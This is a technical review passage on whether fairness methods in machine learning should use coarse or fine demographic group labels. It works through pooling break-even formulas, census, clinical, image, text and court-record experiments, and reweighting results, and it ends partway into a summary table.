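Overfitting can explain why coarse labels sometimes did better in the census experiment only if it gets worse when the same people are divided into finer groups. The bounds make this plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. Laakom and colleagues varied the amount of data but always used two groups, and left attributes with more values to future work. Cherepanova and colleagues constrained only the gap between men and women. Cotter and colleagues had 16 countries but did not try merging them into regions.

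Reducing the amount of data is a poor substitute for changing the labels. With fewer people, the model learns less about everyone, so its predictions get worse for all groups. Finer labels keep the same people in the data but make the constraint depend on more rates, each measured on fewer people. Kim and colleagues came closest to changing the labels when they varied the minimum group size. But they only stopped applying the constraint separately to groups below the minimum, while a coarse label would also combine each of those groups with a similar one.

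A direct test would train classifiers that differ only in whether the constraint uses coarse or fine group labels, then compare each classifier's gaps between fine groups on the training data with its gaps on an equally large sample of new people. Classifiers trained without the constraint would show how much the gaps grow through ordinary overfitting.

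## When are two groups alike enough to share a label?

A shared label helps a small group only if the other groups under that label resemble it in the ways that matter for the prediction. Whether a group is homogeneous in Wang and colleagues' sense, and so best served by a single rule, depends on the task and the model as well as on its members. Two groups might share a good rule for predicting income but need different rules for predicting commuting time.

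A common name is weak evidence that people are alike in this way. Wang and colleagues give the example of disability, which groups people who face a shared hardship but may have no particular trait in common. They also warn that a model may learn little about gay women from data on gay men. Every category contains some variation, so the practical question is how much variation a group can contain before a shared label does harm.

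### Three ways groups can differ

Let x be a person's features and y the true label. Two groups can differ in how common each set of features is, how often the outcome (y = 1) occurs, and how likely the outcome is for people with given features, P(y = 1 | x).

Two groups may differ only in how their features are distributed, which statisticians call covariate shift. One group may have more graduates, for instance, while a graduate has the same chance of a high income in either group. The same prediction rule is then right for both groups, provided the model is flexible enough to learn it. Their TPRs may still differ, as in the earlier example where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other were graduates, but separate rules would not make anyone's prediction more accurate.

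Pfohl and colleagues treat label shift as a separate case. Here high earners have the same mix of features in both groups, and so do low earners, but one group has fewer high earners. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with features x is a high earner are

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)].

The first bracket is the same in both groups, and the second differs only between groups. One rule therefore ranks the members of each group correctly, and a single number per group adjusts for the difference in the second bracket. If half of group A and a fifth of group B are high earners, the second bracket is 1 for A and 0.25 for B. Someone whose first bracket is 3 then has a 75 percent chance of a high income in A and a 43 percent chance in B. A model trained on A gives that person a score of 0.75 in either group. To mark people in B positive only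 when their real chance is above one half, a developer would raise B's cut-off on this score from 0.5 to 0.8.

That change makes decisions about group B more accurate but lowers B's TPR. With one cut-off for everyone, the two TPRs would be equal, because the high earners in both groups have the same features. A group-specific cut-off can therefore correct for a difference in outcome frequency, but a developer who wants equal TPRs may not want that correction.

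Differences in how features relate to the outcome matter most for a shared prediction rule, because no choice of cut-off can correct for them. For example, graduates in group A might usually earn more than experienced workers without a degree, while in group B the order is reversed because employers do not recognise degrees from abroad. A model trained on A would rank B's graduates above B's experienced workers wherever the cut-off is. Predicting earnings in B requires different weights on schooling and experience.

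How much it matters depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart without a label. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, a different team from the one that ran the census experiment, compared one classifier that does not receive the group label with separate classifiers for each group. They define the benefit of splitting as

(worst-off group's loss under the best shared classifier) − (worst-off group's loss under the best separate classifiers).

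Separate classifiers provably improve most on a shared one when the groups have similar features but different relationships between features and outcome. Suppose everyone in two groups is a graduate of the same age and occupation, with an 80 percent chance of a high income in one group and a 40 percent chance in the other. A shared classifier must give everyone the same score. The best score for the worse-served group is 0.6, which is off by 0.2 for everyone, while separate classifiers could be exactly right. If the groups had no features in common, a flexible shared classifier could learn both rules, because the features would show which one to apply. In ACSIncome, place of birth can show this.

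Similar features are therefore a poor reason to merge two groups, because a shared rule performs poorly when the groups have similar features that relate differently to the outcome. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also prove that with unlimited data, splitting never worsens average performance for any group. With limited data, it can, because of overfitting.

### The break-even point

The simplest case is estimating a single rate. Let a small group have n cases and a true rate of p, and let a much larger group have a true rate of q. An estimate from the small group's own cases has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error. Using the larger group's rate instead involves almost no sampling noise, but it is wrong by the difference between the groups, so its squared error is (p − q)². Borrowing gives the better estimate when

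(p − q)² < p(1 − p)/n, or equivalently |p − q| < √( p(1 − p)/n ).

The break-even difference is thus one standard error of the small group's own rate. The table shows it for p = 0.5.

| Cases in the small group | Borrowing wins if the true rates differ by less than |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12.9 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 625 | 2 points |
| 2,500 | 1 point |

Whether two groups should share a label depends on their size as well as their similarity. If a group of 100 differs from its larger neighbour by 4 points, using the neighbour's data gives a squared error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0025 for the group's own data. If a group of 2,500 differs from its neighbour by only 2 points, using the neighbour's data gives a squared error of 0.0004, compared with 0.0001 for its own. The second pair should therefore have separate labels, even though its groups are more alike. The same two groups could also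 be better off sharing a label in one year's survey and having separate labels after a few more years of data collection.

A coarse label mixes the two groups' cases instead of replacing one set with the other. If the larger group has N cases and p(1 − p) is about the same in both groups, a little algebra gives the condition

|p − q| < √( p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/N) ).

When N is very large, this condition is the same as before. When the groups are equal in size, they can differ by about 1.4 times as much before pooling stops helping. The condition is the same for both groups, so pooling either helps both or harms both, but each group's gain or loss is proportional to the square of the other group's size. If one group has ten times as many cases, the smaller one gains or loses a hundred times as much as the larger one.

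A prediction rule requires estimating more numbers than a single rate does. In ordinary linear regression, the error due to noise grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases. A group therefore needs about ten times as many cases to support its own ten-coefficient rule as to support its own cut-off, if borrowing data from other groups adds the same error in both cases. A group can thus be large enough for a separate cut-off but too small for a separate rule.

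The formula is hard to apply because a developer doesn't know p − q and has to estimate it from the same small sample. The standard error of that estimate is at least as large as the break-even difference. With 100 cases, a measured difference of 5 points could easily come from a true difference of 0 or 10. Data from the small group can settle the question when the groups are very different, but not when the difference is near the break-even point. Partial pooling avoids the all-or-nothing choice by giving each source of data some weight.

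### Training on one group and testing on another

Wang and colleagues measured similarity directly among four groups in the Californian census data: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They trained their baseline neural network on each group separately, using an equal number of people from each, and tested every version on Black women, the smallest group. They used AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks people, because post-processing can correct for differences in outcome frequency with very few parameters. The table shows AUC in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals from five trials. ACSPublicCoverage predicts whether someone on a low income has public health insurance.

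| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| ACSTravelTime | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

For income, the choice of training group made no clear difference. But for commuting, the model trained on White men beat chance, which is 50, by only about half as much as the model trained on Black women did. The differences for public coverage are small, and the interval for Black men overlaps the one for Black women.

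In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested whether a mixture of related groups could stand in for Black women on the two tasks where a difference had appeared. They trained on Black men and White women in whichever ratio gave the best AUC on a validation set of Black women. They then replaced some of these people with Black women, keeping the total number fixed. On ACSPublicCoverage the replacement hardly improved the AUC, so the model had already learned most of what it needed from people who shared either race or gender with the test group. On ACSTravelTime the AUC rose, which suggests that some patterns were specific to Black women. Wang and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy. Choosing the ratio also required labelled data from Black women, so the experiment shows an upper limit on what related groups could contribute.

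These experiments used training sets of equal size, so they measure how similar the groups are, but not how much extra data from a similar group would make up for the difference. They show that training on data from Black women predicts Black women's commutes better than training on data from the same number of White men. A developer choosing labels usually has to choose between samples of different sizes, perhaps fifty people from the small group and several thousand from similar groups.

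In the three-level experiment, the smallest gap came from a coarse labelling on ACSTravelTime, even though the travel result suggests that groups are least alike on that task. The two results involve different groups, and Black women and White men could follow different commuting patterns while Hmong and Cambodian workers follow similar ones. The fine Asian and Pacific Islander groups may also have been small enough for pooling to help despite real differences between them.

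The most likely explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. GRY probably had a tiny gap in average scores because it gave nearly everyone with a long commute a similar score, which doesn't require the groups to be alike.

### Variation inside coarse racial groups

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied how much fine groups can differ, using data on about 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients to one Boston hospital. They divided patients into four coarse groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) and 26 fine ones. Patients who had given only a coarse race formed a fine group of their own, which included 92 percent of White patients and 39 percent of Asian patients.

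The researchers examined predictions of three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45 percent of visits), death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6 percent), and a return to the emergency department within three days of discharge (3 percent). They tested two established scores based on age and vital signs, and trained a logistic regression for each outcome on 64 features such as age, symptoms and medical history. None of the five scores used race as an input.

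For the three trained models, they measured false positive rates, false negative rates, AUC, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher when the outcome is common. They then compared the standard deviation among the four coarse groups with the average standard deviation among the fine groups within each coarse group. The variation within coarse groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, sometimes more than twice as large. For several of these combinations, performance varied more among the five Asian groups than among the four coarse groups.

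Some of that variation must be noise, since small groups produce more scattered figures. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the coarse groups until their average size matched that of the fine groups, and the same 9 combinations came out ahead. The check is only partial, because a few very large groups dominate the average. Even the smallest coarse group would still have had about 1,700 patients after shrinking, making it larger than 15 of the 26 fine groups. But chance does not explain all the variation, because every coarse group still contained fine groups whose results differed significantly from its own after a strict correction for 312 comparisons.

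Movva and colleagues examined four possible causes. Sample size explained little. For admissions and critical outcomes, a fine group's size was not significantly correlated with any of the measures. Outcome frequency explained much more. Across the fine groups, it had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.88 with the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the precision-recall area. For example, the hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients overall, and the model made more false negatives and fewer false positives for Brazilian patients.

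Features also differed. Hypothyroidism diagnoses were 2.9 times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients, and alcohol abuse diagnoses were 3.5 times as common among Korean patients.

To test whether features relate to outcomes differently across fine groups, they fitted two regressions within each coarse group. The first gave each fine group its own offset, which raises or lowers all its members' scores together, much as a separate cut-off would. The second also gave each fine group its own coefficient for each feature, and it fitted significantly better in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was return visits by Asian patients. In three of the four coarse groups, the same severity rating, which nurses give on arrival, was associated with a different risk of a critical outcome depending on the fine group.

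This is evidence that the groups are not exactly alike, but it is weaker evidence that they need separate rules. The test treats visits as independent, although many patients came more than once. It also relies on large samples. At the overall rate of 6 percent, the 774 visits by Korean patients would include only about 46 critical outcomes for estimating dozens of coefficients. With hundreds of thousands of visits overall, even a trivial difference in coefficients can be statistically significant.

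The AUC results suggest that some of these differences hardly affected how patients were ranked. For admissions, no fine group's AUC differed significantly from its coarse group's among Asian, Hispanic or White patients, although error rates did. A shared rule with separate cut-offs might therefore serve many of these groups reasonably well for that outcome. Movva and colleagues used fine labels in their regressions only to test for differences between groups. They did not examine whether adding those labels to the risk scores would reduce the gaps. Their results therefore strongly support evaluating on fine groups but leave open which labels to use in training.

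### Sharing a model without sharing a label

Fine groups can also share a prediction rule while keeping separate labels in the training objective. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) analyses a single model trained for all groups to minimise some combination of their losses, such as the average or the loss of the worst-off group.

This protects small groups from overfitting, because the majority's data rule out many of the models that might have fitted the small group's sample by luck. For each group, the proof first fixes the data of all the other groups. It then keeps only the models that training could still plausibly choose, and measures how well this restricted set can fit pure noise. With high probability, the difference between a group's true and training loss is at most

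2R* + 2r × √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ),

where R* is the Rademacher complexity of the restricted set, r is the range of possible losses, m is the number of people in the group, and δ sets how often the guarantee may fail. The other groups' data can shrink the first term but not the second, which still depends on the group's own size.

In a small illustration with three groups, the restriction lowered the estimated complexity from 0.183 to 0.135 for a group of 500 people and from 0.075 to 0.046 for a group of 3,000. For the largest group, with 6,500 people, it fell only from 0.047 to 0.046. The smaller groups gain the most because their own data rule out the fewest models.

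Cousins and colleagues then simulated a prediction task with 15 features and three groups that made up 75, 20 and 5 percent of the data. The true coefficient on each feature was 0.3 in the largest group, 0.1 in the middle one and 0.2 in the smallest. For the two smaller groups, the shared models almost always had a lower test loss than models trained on each group alone. For the smallest group, the separate model had a lower loss than the shared one only at the largest size tested, when the group had about 1,638 people. This fits the break-even argument, which predicts that separate rules do better once a group is large enough.

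The researchers built this example with groups similar enough for sharing to help, so it shows how sharing can help but not how often it would help real groups. They also warn that a model trained on average loss may serve a minority poorly if the majority is unlike it and a smaller group is more similar. In that case, they suggest giving more weight to the similar groups. Their bounds apply to each group's loss, and low loss in every group does not guarantee a small TPR gap.

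### When a label makes predictions worse for the group that supplies it

A group label can also do harm without overfitting. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) compare models that receive group attributes with a generic model that does not. They say a model should use these attributes only if each group does at least as well as it would under the generic model and no group would get better predictions by claiming to be a different group.

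A sleep apnoea model for 1,152 patients failed the first condition. Adding age group and sex to a logistic regression reduced the overall training error from 20.4 to 19.4 percent, and reduced the error for women under 30 from 38.1 to 26.8 percent. But the error rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60, and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30. Overfitting cannot explain these increases, because it would lower the error on the training data.

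The model had one adjustment for age and one for sex, and could only add them together. An invented example from the same paper shows how this can fail.

| Group | True label | Errors by the generic model | Errors with added age and sex adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | Negative | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | Negative | 0 | 0 |

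The model has to raise scores for being young and for being female to classify young men and older women correctly. Young women receive both increases, so the model misclassifies all of them. Total errors still fall from 50 to 24, so training selects this model. A separate label for each combination of age and sex would fix this case. It would not help a group that needs different weights on the other features, because the label by itself only shifts the whole group's scores up or down.

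Training a separate model for each group removes both limitations but gives each model less data. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this on six clinical datasets. The next table shows the reduction in test error, in percentage points, from using separate logistic regressions instead of a generic one. A negative number means the error rose.

| Dataset | Patients | Overall | Group that gained most | Group that did worst |
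|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 181 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| apnea | 1,152 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| cardio_eicu | 1,341 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| cardio_mimic | 5,289 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| saps | 7,797 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |
| mortality | 25,366 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |

In the three smallest datasets, some group lost about 8 points with separate models. In two of the three largest, no group lost more than 0.6. The exception is saps, which divides patients by age and HIV status. It may include very few patients with HIV, and so have small groups despite its overall size. The figures for small groups are noisy because each test set contained only a fifth of the patients, or about 36 people in the heart data.

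Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that a gain of ε on the training data carries over to new patients, with high probability, once the group's size exceeds a bound that grows roughly in proportion to D/ε², where D reflects how flexible the model is. A gain half as large therefore requires about four times as many patients, as in the break-even formula.

Their last case is a model that predicts deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race to the model lowered its overall test error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Error for the men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. Black men in this sample were better off with no label than with a simple adjustment, and better off still with a model trained only on them, which would have cut their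 error by 15.6 points. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend giving a clinical model patients' race only when there is evidence that this improves its predictions, but still collecting it to check how the model performs for each group.

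## What have tests on images, text and court records found?

The census experiment compared three labellings of the same people. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, a larger experiment with images and text, compared up to 15 groupings of the same examples. It used four training methods and four datasets, trained 306 models, and averaged each result over three runs. Its groups differ mainly in how often a misleading clue gives the right answer, so it examines a cause of unfairness other than small samples.

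### A clue that works better in one group

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the outcome that holds in the training data but not where the classifier is used. The researchers modelled their spurious correlation on a real chest X-ray classifier that worked better for one sex than for the other. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data had not closed the gap. Later work found that men's and women's X-rays differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier treated as signs of disease. The classifier worked equally well for both sexes on test images balanced for these objects.

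The experiment recreates this situation with three yes-or-no variables. Y is the true label. A is an attribute that usually matches Y in the training data but is unrelated to it in the test data. S is a second attribute that splits the examples in half, and A matches Y more often in one half than in the other.

| Dataset | Y (label to predict) | A (misleading clue) | S (second attribute) | Examples |
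|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Whether a handwritten digit is even | Black or white background | Red or green digit | 60,000 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blonde hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, A matches Y in 95 percent of examples in one S group and 80 percent in the other. In the test data, they match in half the examples in each group. On data like its training data, a CheXpert model that predicts from the pacemaker alone would be right for 95 percent of one sex and 80 percent of the other. A developer who saw this 15-point gap might well try to fix it by balancing the sexes, although the cause is the pacemaker. On the test data, the model would be right half the time for both sexes.

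The real models relied on the clue, though not quite that heavily. With ordinary training, accuracy on CheXpert fell from 0.90 on validation data, which had the same bias as the training data, to 0.66 on the test data. On MNIST it fell from 0.94 to 0.70.

### Which groupings helped

Two of the four methods reweight the examples. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, and resampling draws examples from every group equally often. The other two change the model. DomainInd trains a separate final layer for each group, while CFair trains the model to form similar internal representations of different groups. The researchers never used Y to define groups for these two methods, because a final layer trained only on positive cases could not learn to tell them from negative ones.

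The next table gives results for the two reweighting methods, averaged over the four datasets. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on the two S groups, whatever grouping it used in training.

| Grouping used in training | Groups | Accuracy on the worse S group | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random | 4 | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| S | 2 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
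| A | 2 | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| S and Y | 4 | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| S and Y, each group halved at random | 8 | 0.700 | 0.072 |
| Whether A matches Y | 2 | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| A and Y | 4 | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| A and Y, each group halved at random | 8 | 0.778 | 0.041 |
| A, Y and S | 8 | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by S, the attribute on which a developer would have noticed the gap, worked no better than grouping at random. Grouping by A and Y raised the worse group's accuracy by about 7 points, even though it ignored S. The researchers conclude that a gap between groups is not enough reason to use those groups in training, though they still recommend evaluating on them.

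How the groups were defined mattered much more than how many there were. Two groups, one with the examples where A matches Y and one with the rest, worked far better than eight groups based on S and Y. Randomly splitting every group in half made no significant difference.

Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. Accuracy varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the drop from 0.705 to 0.694 under S is not clear evidence of harm. The full set of 16 combinations of dataset and method gives stronger evidence, because grouping by S lowered the AUC in 10 of them, by as much as 0.14 with CFair on MNIST. The gap column mostly reflects MNIST, where the baseline gap was 0.19, compared with 0.05 on CheXpert and below 0.01 on the other two datasets.

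Mislabelled groups hurt accuracy less than useless groups did. When the researchers scrambled half of the A and Y group labels, accuracy for the worse S group was 0.741, still above the baseline.

### Recovering the unbiased mixture

According to the researchers, a grouping helps if changing the weights of its groups can make the biased training data resemble the unbiased test data. They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

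Y, A and S have eight possible combinations, and each makes up 1/8 of the test data. The next table shows their shares of the training data. Each row covers two combinations, one for each value of Y.

| Combination | Test share | Training share | Training share after weighting the A-and-Y groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First S group, A matches Y | 0.125 | 0.2375 | 0.1357 |
| First S group, A does not match | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
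| Second S group, A matches Y | 0.125 | 0.2000 | 0.1143 |
| Second S group, A does not match | 0.125 | 0.0500 | 0.2000 |

If q is a combination's test share and p its training share, the divergence is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all eight combinations. Since each row counts twice and 2 × 0.125 = ¼, the original training data give

¼ × [ln(0.125/0.2375) + ln(0.125/0.0125) + ln(0.125/0.2) + ln(0.125/0.05)]
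= ¼ × (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527.

Most of this comes from the second row, the rarest combination. Weighting the four A-and-Y groups equally makes that combination four times as common, and the divergence falls to

¼ × (−0.082 + 0.090 + 0.916 − 0.470) = 0.113.

Grouping by all three variables makes every combination its own group. Equal weights then give each group a share of 1/8, so the divergence is zero.

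These results match the values printed in the paper, but its formula puts the two distributions in the opposite order. That order would give divergences of 0.344 and 0.098 instead of 0.527 and 0.113. The groupings rank the same either way, so the slip does not affect the argument.

The calculation also explains why resampling by S failed. Each S group already makes up half of the training data, so drawing from both equally often leaves the mixture unchanged and is almost the same as ordinary training. Grouping by A, by Y, or by S and Y together also leaves the mixture unchanged, and the divergence stays at 0.527 in every case. This follows from how the researchers built the data. In a real dataset with far more men than women, balancing the sexes would change the mixture, which could help or hurt.

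Adding S to A and Y is a case where finer labels correct a real imbalance. After equal weighting by A and Y alone, A still matches Y in 73 percent of the first S group but only 36 percent of the second, and a model with access to S could exploit both patterns. Equal weighting by all three variables brings both figures to 50 percent. But accuracy rose only from 0.779 to 0.792, a small gain compared with the variation between runs.

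A standard bound connects the divergence to errors:

test error ≤ error on the reweighted training data + √(divergence / 2).

At 0.527, the last term of the bound is 0.51, so the bound guarantees almost nothing in a yes-or-no task, where guessing is wrong half the time. At 0.113, the last term is 0.24. The bound assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both datasets.

Across the four datasets, the correlation between low divergence and high AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between those two clusters. A developer could also rarely calculate the divergence in advance, since that requires knowing both the misleading clue and the make-up of the data the model will be used on.

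### Why random halves change nothing

Suppose a group contains 200 examples, 40 from the first S group and 160 from the second. Splitting it at random gives two halves, each with about 20 examples from the first and 80 from the second. If the halves receive weights w₁ and w₂, together they contribute the same mixture as the whole group with weight w₁ + w₂. No weights for the halves can produce a mixture that was unavailable before, so the lowest possible divergence cannot change. Under resampling, each of four groups has a weight of 1/4, and each of eight halves has a weight of 1/8, so the two halves of a group still have a total weight of 1/4.

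Real fine groups, such as Hmong and Japanese adults, may need different prediction rules, whereas two random halves of a group never do. Real fine groups can also be much smaller than the random halves. Even in CheXpert, the smallest dataset, the smallest random halves would have had about 100 images, while the smallest groups in the census experiment had perhaps 15 positive training cases.

The third difference is that real labels often split some groups and leave others whole. With White, Black and Asian Pacific Islander as the three groups, resampling draws a third of its examples from each. If a developer splits only the last group into ten, Asian Pacific Islanders make up ten of the twelve groups and therefore ten twelfths of the examples. This changes the makeup of the training data before any overfitting occurs. The random-halves experiment avoids this by splitting every group.

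One experiment used real coarse and fine labels on Civil Comments. It replaced "mentions gender" with separate groups for comments that mention men and comments that mention another gender, and replaced "mentions religion" with a specific mention of Christianity. Neither change significantly affected the AUC under resampling or group DRO. But if these groupings left out the class label Y, as their description suggests, neither the coarse nor the fine version could have broken the spurious correlation, so similar results would be expected from both.

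Some evidence suggests that moderately small groups are not always a problem. Grouping by all three variables did best on average, although the smallest CheXpert groups it produced had at most about 40 images. The trends were also similar when the researchers cut MNIST from 60,000 images to 7,000. They used group DRO with an adjustment for group size, which may have helped.

Results from a fifth method, Just Train Twice, hint that fine labels can cause trouble. The method trains one model, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. It needs group labels only to choose its settings on validation data. On CheXpert, choosing settings with A and Y gave an AUC of 0.791, while choosing them with all three variables gave 0.682, below the ordinary model's 0.740. Halving the S-and-Y groups at random also lowered the AUC, from 0.791 to 0.734. The smallest of the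 eight groups makes up only 1.25 percent of the validation data, so the choice of settings may have depended on a few X-rays. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only three runs and the three-variable labels caused no such drop on the other datasets.

The researchers advise that finer groups are unlikely to harm performance and may help a developer who does not know which attribute is causing the problem. Their results support this when groups have at least dozens of examples and the method reweights them. The study did not test how fairness constraints behave with as little data as the smallest census groups have, so its results do not support the advice for those groups.

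### When a group's share of the data matters

Reweighting can only help a group if the model responds to more data from that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They did this for many pairs of groups in X-rays, skin images, comments and coloured digits.

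The effect of training on a group's data varied greatly. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether all of its additional training images came from older patients or none did, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit: how rare the group was in the original training data, how poorly the model had performed on it, and how imbalanced its positive and negative cases were.

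Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of changing groups' shares of the training data depends on how far apart the groups are in the numbers the model computes from an image or text before making a decision. They prove a version of this for the case where only the model's last layer is retrained. In that case, if the two groups' internal numbers have nearly the same distribution among examples with the same true label, changing the groups' shares cannot change either group's accuracy much.

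This is a way to judge whether two fine groups could share a label for reweighting. If their examples are hardly distinguishable inside the model, giving each group its own weight will have little effect. But the test cannot reveal differences that the model has not learned to detect. Also, all the experiments compared two groups at a time instead of splitting a coarse group into several fine ones.

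### Constraining more attributes in court records

The COMPAS experiment by Lee and colleagues is closer to the census experiment because it used a penalty during training. A penalty on the gap between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants left differences among the finer ethnic groups, and a penalty on all the protected attributes reduced them. The second penalty both used finer ethnic labels and covered gender, so the comparison is a poor guide to the effect of the finer ethnic labels alone. The paper shows the results in charts without giving the numbers.

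The fairness measure is demographic parity, which requires similar predictions for every group regardless of the true outcome. It is estimated from everyone in a group, not just the positive cases, so it is somewhat less noisy than a true positive rate. The penalty, based on distance covariance, compares pairs of people and grows when pairs who differ in ethnicity, gender or age also tend to receive different predictions. In a large enough population, it is zero only if predictions are unrelated to every combination of those attributes.

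In the main experiment, the researchers added age as a protected attribute and merged Asian and Native American defendants into "Other" because these groups made up less than 1 percent of the sample. On test data, the penalty cut the between-group share of variation in predictions from 0.25 to 0.09, while accuracy fell from 66.3 to 63.2 percent. With the penalty, the share was higher on the training data, at 0.14, so there is no sign of fairness overfitting by this measure.

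This measure would detect overfitting in tiny groups poorly, though, because it weights each group by its size. Differences remained among the youngest and oldest defendants in some groups. The training data included only 71 people over 65, and only five of them were men in the "Other" category. Distance covariance also averages over all pairs of people, so these five men barely affect the penalty.

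Fine groups caused less difficulty in a larger dataset. Lee and colleagues applied the same method to 100,000 motor insurance policies, using gender and ten regions. The between-group share fell from 0.081 to 0.006 on test data and from 0.075 to 0.004 on training data. They chose a stricter setting for insurance than for COMPAS, so the two tests differ in more than sample size.

### Copying the people in small groups

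Lee and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the differences that remained in COMPAS. More than doubling the penalty brought predictions closer together at most ages, but not at the youngest and oldest. They then returned to the original penalty and duplicated records in the training data until every combination of age, gender and ethnicity had at least 30. Before this, there were fewer than 20 Hispanic men at every age.

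Copying made predictions more even across ages, especially for men in the "Other" category. It also made them considerably less accurate, as measured by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicts 50 percent for everyone scores 0.25.

| Training | Score on validation data |
|---|---|
| Original penalty | 0.218 |
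| Stronger penalty | 0.223 |
| Original penalty with copying | 0.233 |

The model's advantage over the constant guess fell by about half, from 0.032 to 0.017. A second version of the penalty gave similar results.

Copying a small group's records increases its influence without adding information about it. If three people's records are copied to make 30, their average prediction counts in the penalty as though it came from 30 people, but its standard error is still that of three. A flexible model could memorise the three and look fair to their group. Copying also can't help people who are missing from the training data. The only Hispanic men aged 83 were in the validation data, and their predicted rate of reoffending stayed at zero.

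A coarse label would instead combine those three people with others who resemble them. Lee and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

### Merging skin types

*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* found one result that favours fine labels. A model trained on a mixture of skin types 1–2 and 3–4 did worse than separate models for each group. The experiment varied the training images and used no fairness constraint. The researchers combined two public collections of skin photographs, trained every model on 165 images to separate benign from malignant growths, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

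| Training images | AUC on types 1–2 | AUC on types 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1–2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Types 3–4 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The mixture lowered the AUC by 0.03 for each group compared with that group's own model. If mixing did harm only by replacing some of a group's images with less relevant ones, the mixed model should score between the group's own model and the other group's model. Instead, it did no better than the other group's model on types 1–2 and slightly worse on types 3–4. Chance may be part of the reason, because each model's settings were chosen using a validation set of only 33 images.

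Merging gave neither group any extra data in this test, but in practice it could have added a lot. After exclusions, the two collections held 1,173 images of types 1–2, 721 of types 3–4 and only 216 of types 5–6. Setting aside 50 of these 216 for testing left 166, which probably explains the figure of 165. A developer who merged the two lighter groups could have trained on nearly 1,800 images.

Training a separate model for each of the three skin-type groups narrowed the gap between the best and worst AUC to 0.06, from 0.10 for a single model trained on an equal mixture of the groups. The researchers suggest testing label granularity next with oversampling, loss weighting and group DRO, methods where the choice between coarse and fine training labels usually arises.

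### Newer results

The newer *STaR-DRO* (2026) varied the groups in a reweighting method, which gives more weight to groups that are difficult for the model. Changing the groups had almost no effect, though they were groups of text annotations, not people. The experiment applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, on a task of marking passages with codes and more specific sub-codes. Grouping by code gave the best overall results, with sub-codes close behind.

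Two other recent papers found that small groups benefit least from a constraint, though neither varied the labels. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), the best-performing penalty cut average unfairness by 85 percent and removed it for Black and Hispanic non-white patients, with almost no loss of accuracy. Under most versions of the penalty, substantial unfairness remained for Asian patients, the smallest group at 2 percent of the sample. *MIFair* (2026) reports that its penalty worked less well on the Adult census data for under-represented groups, particularly non-White ones, because their estimated probabilities were less reliable.

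The table lists the experiments that varied the groups.

| Source | Data | Method | Coarser and finer groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* | Images and text | Group DRO, resampling | Four groups; the same groups halved at random | No significant difference |
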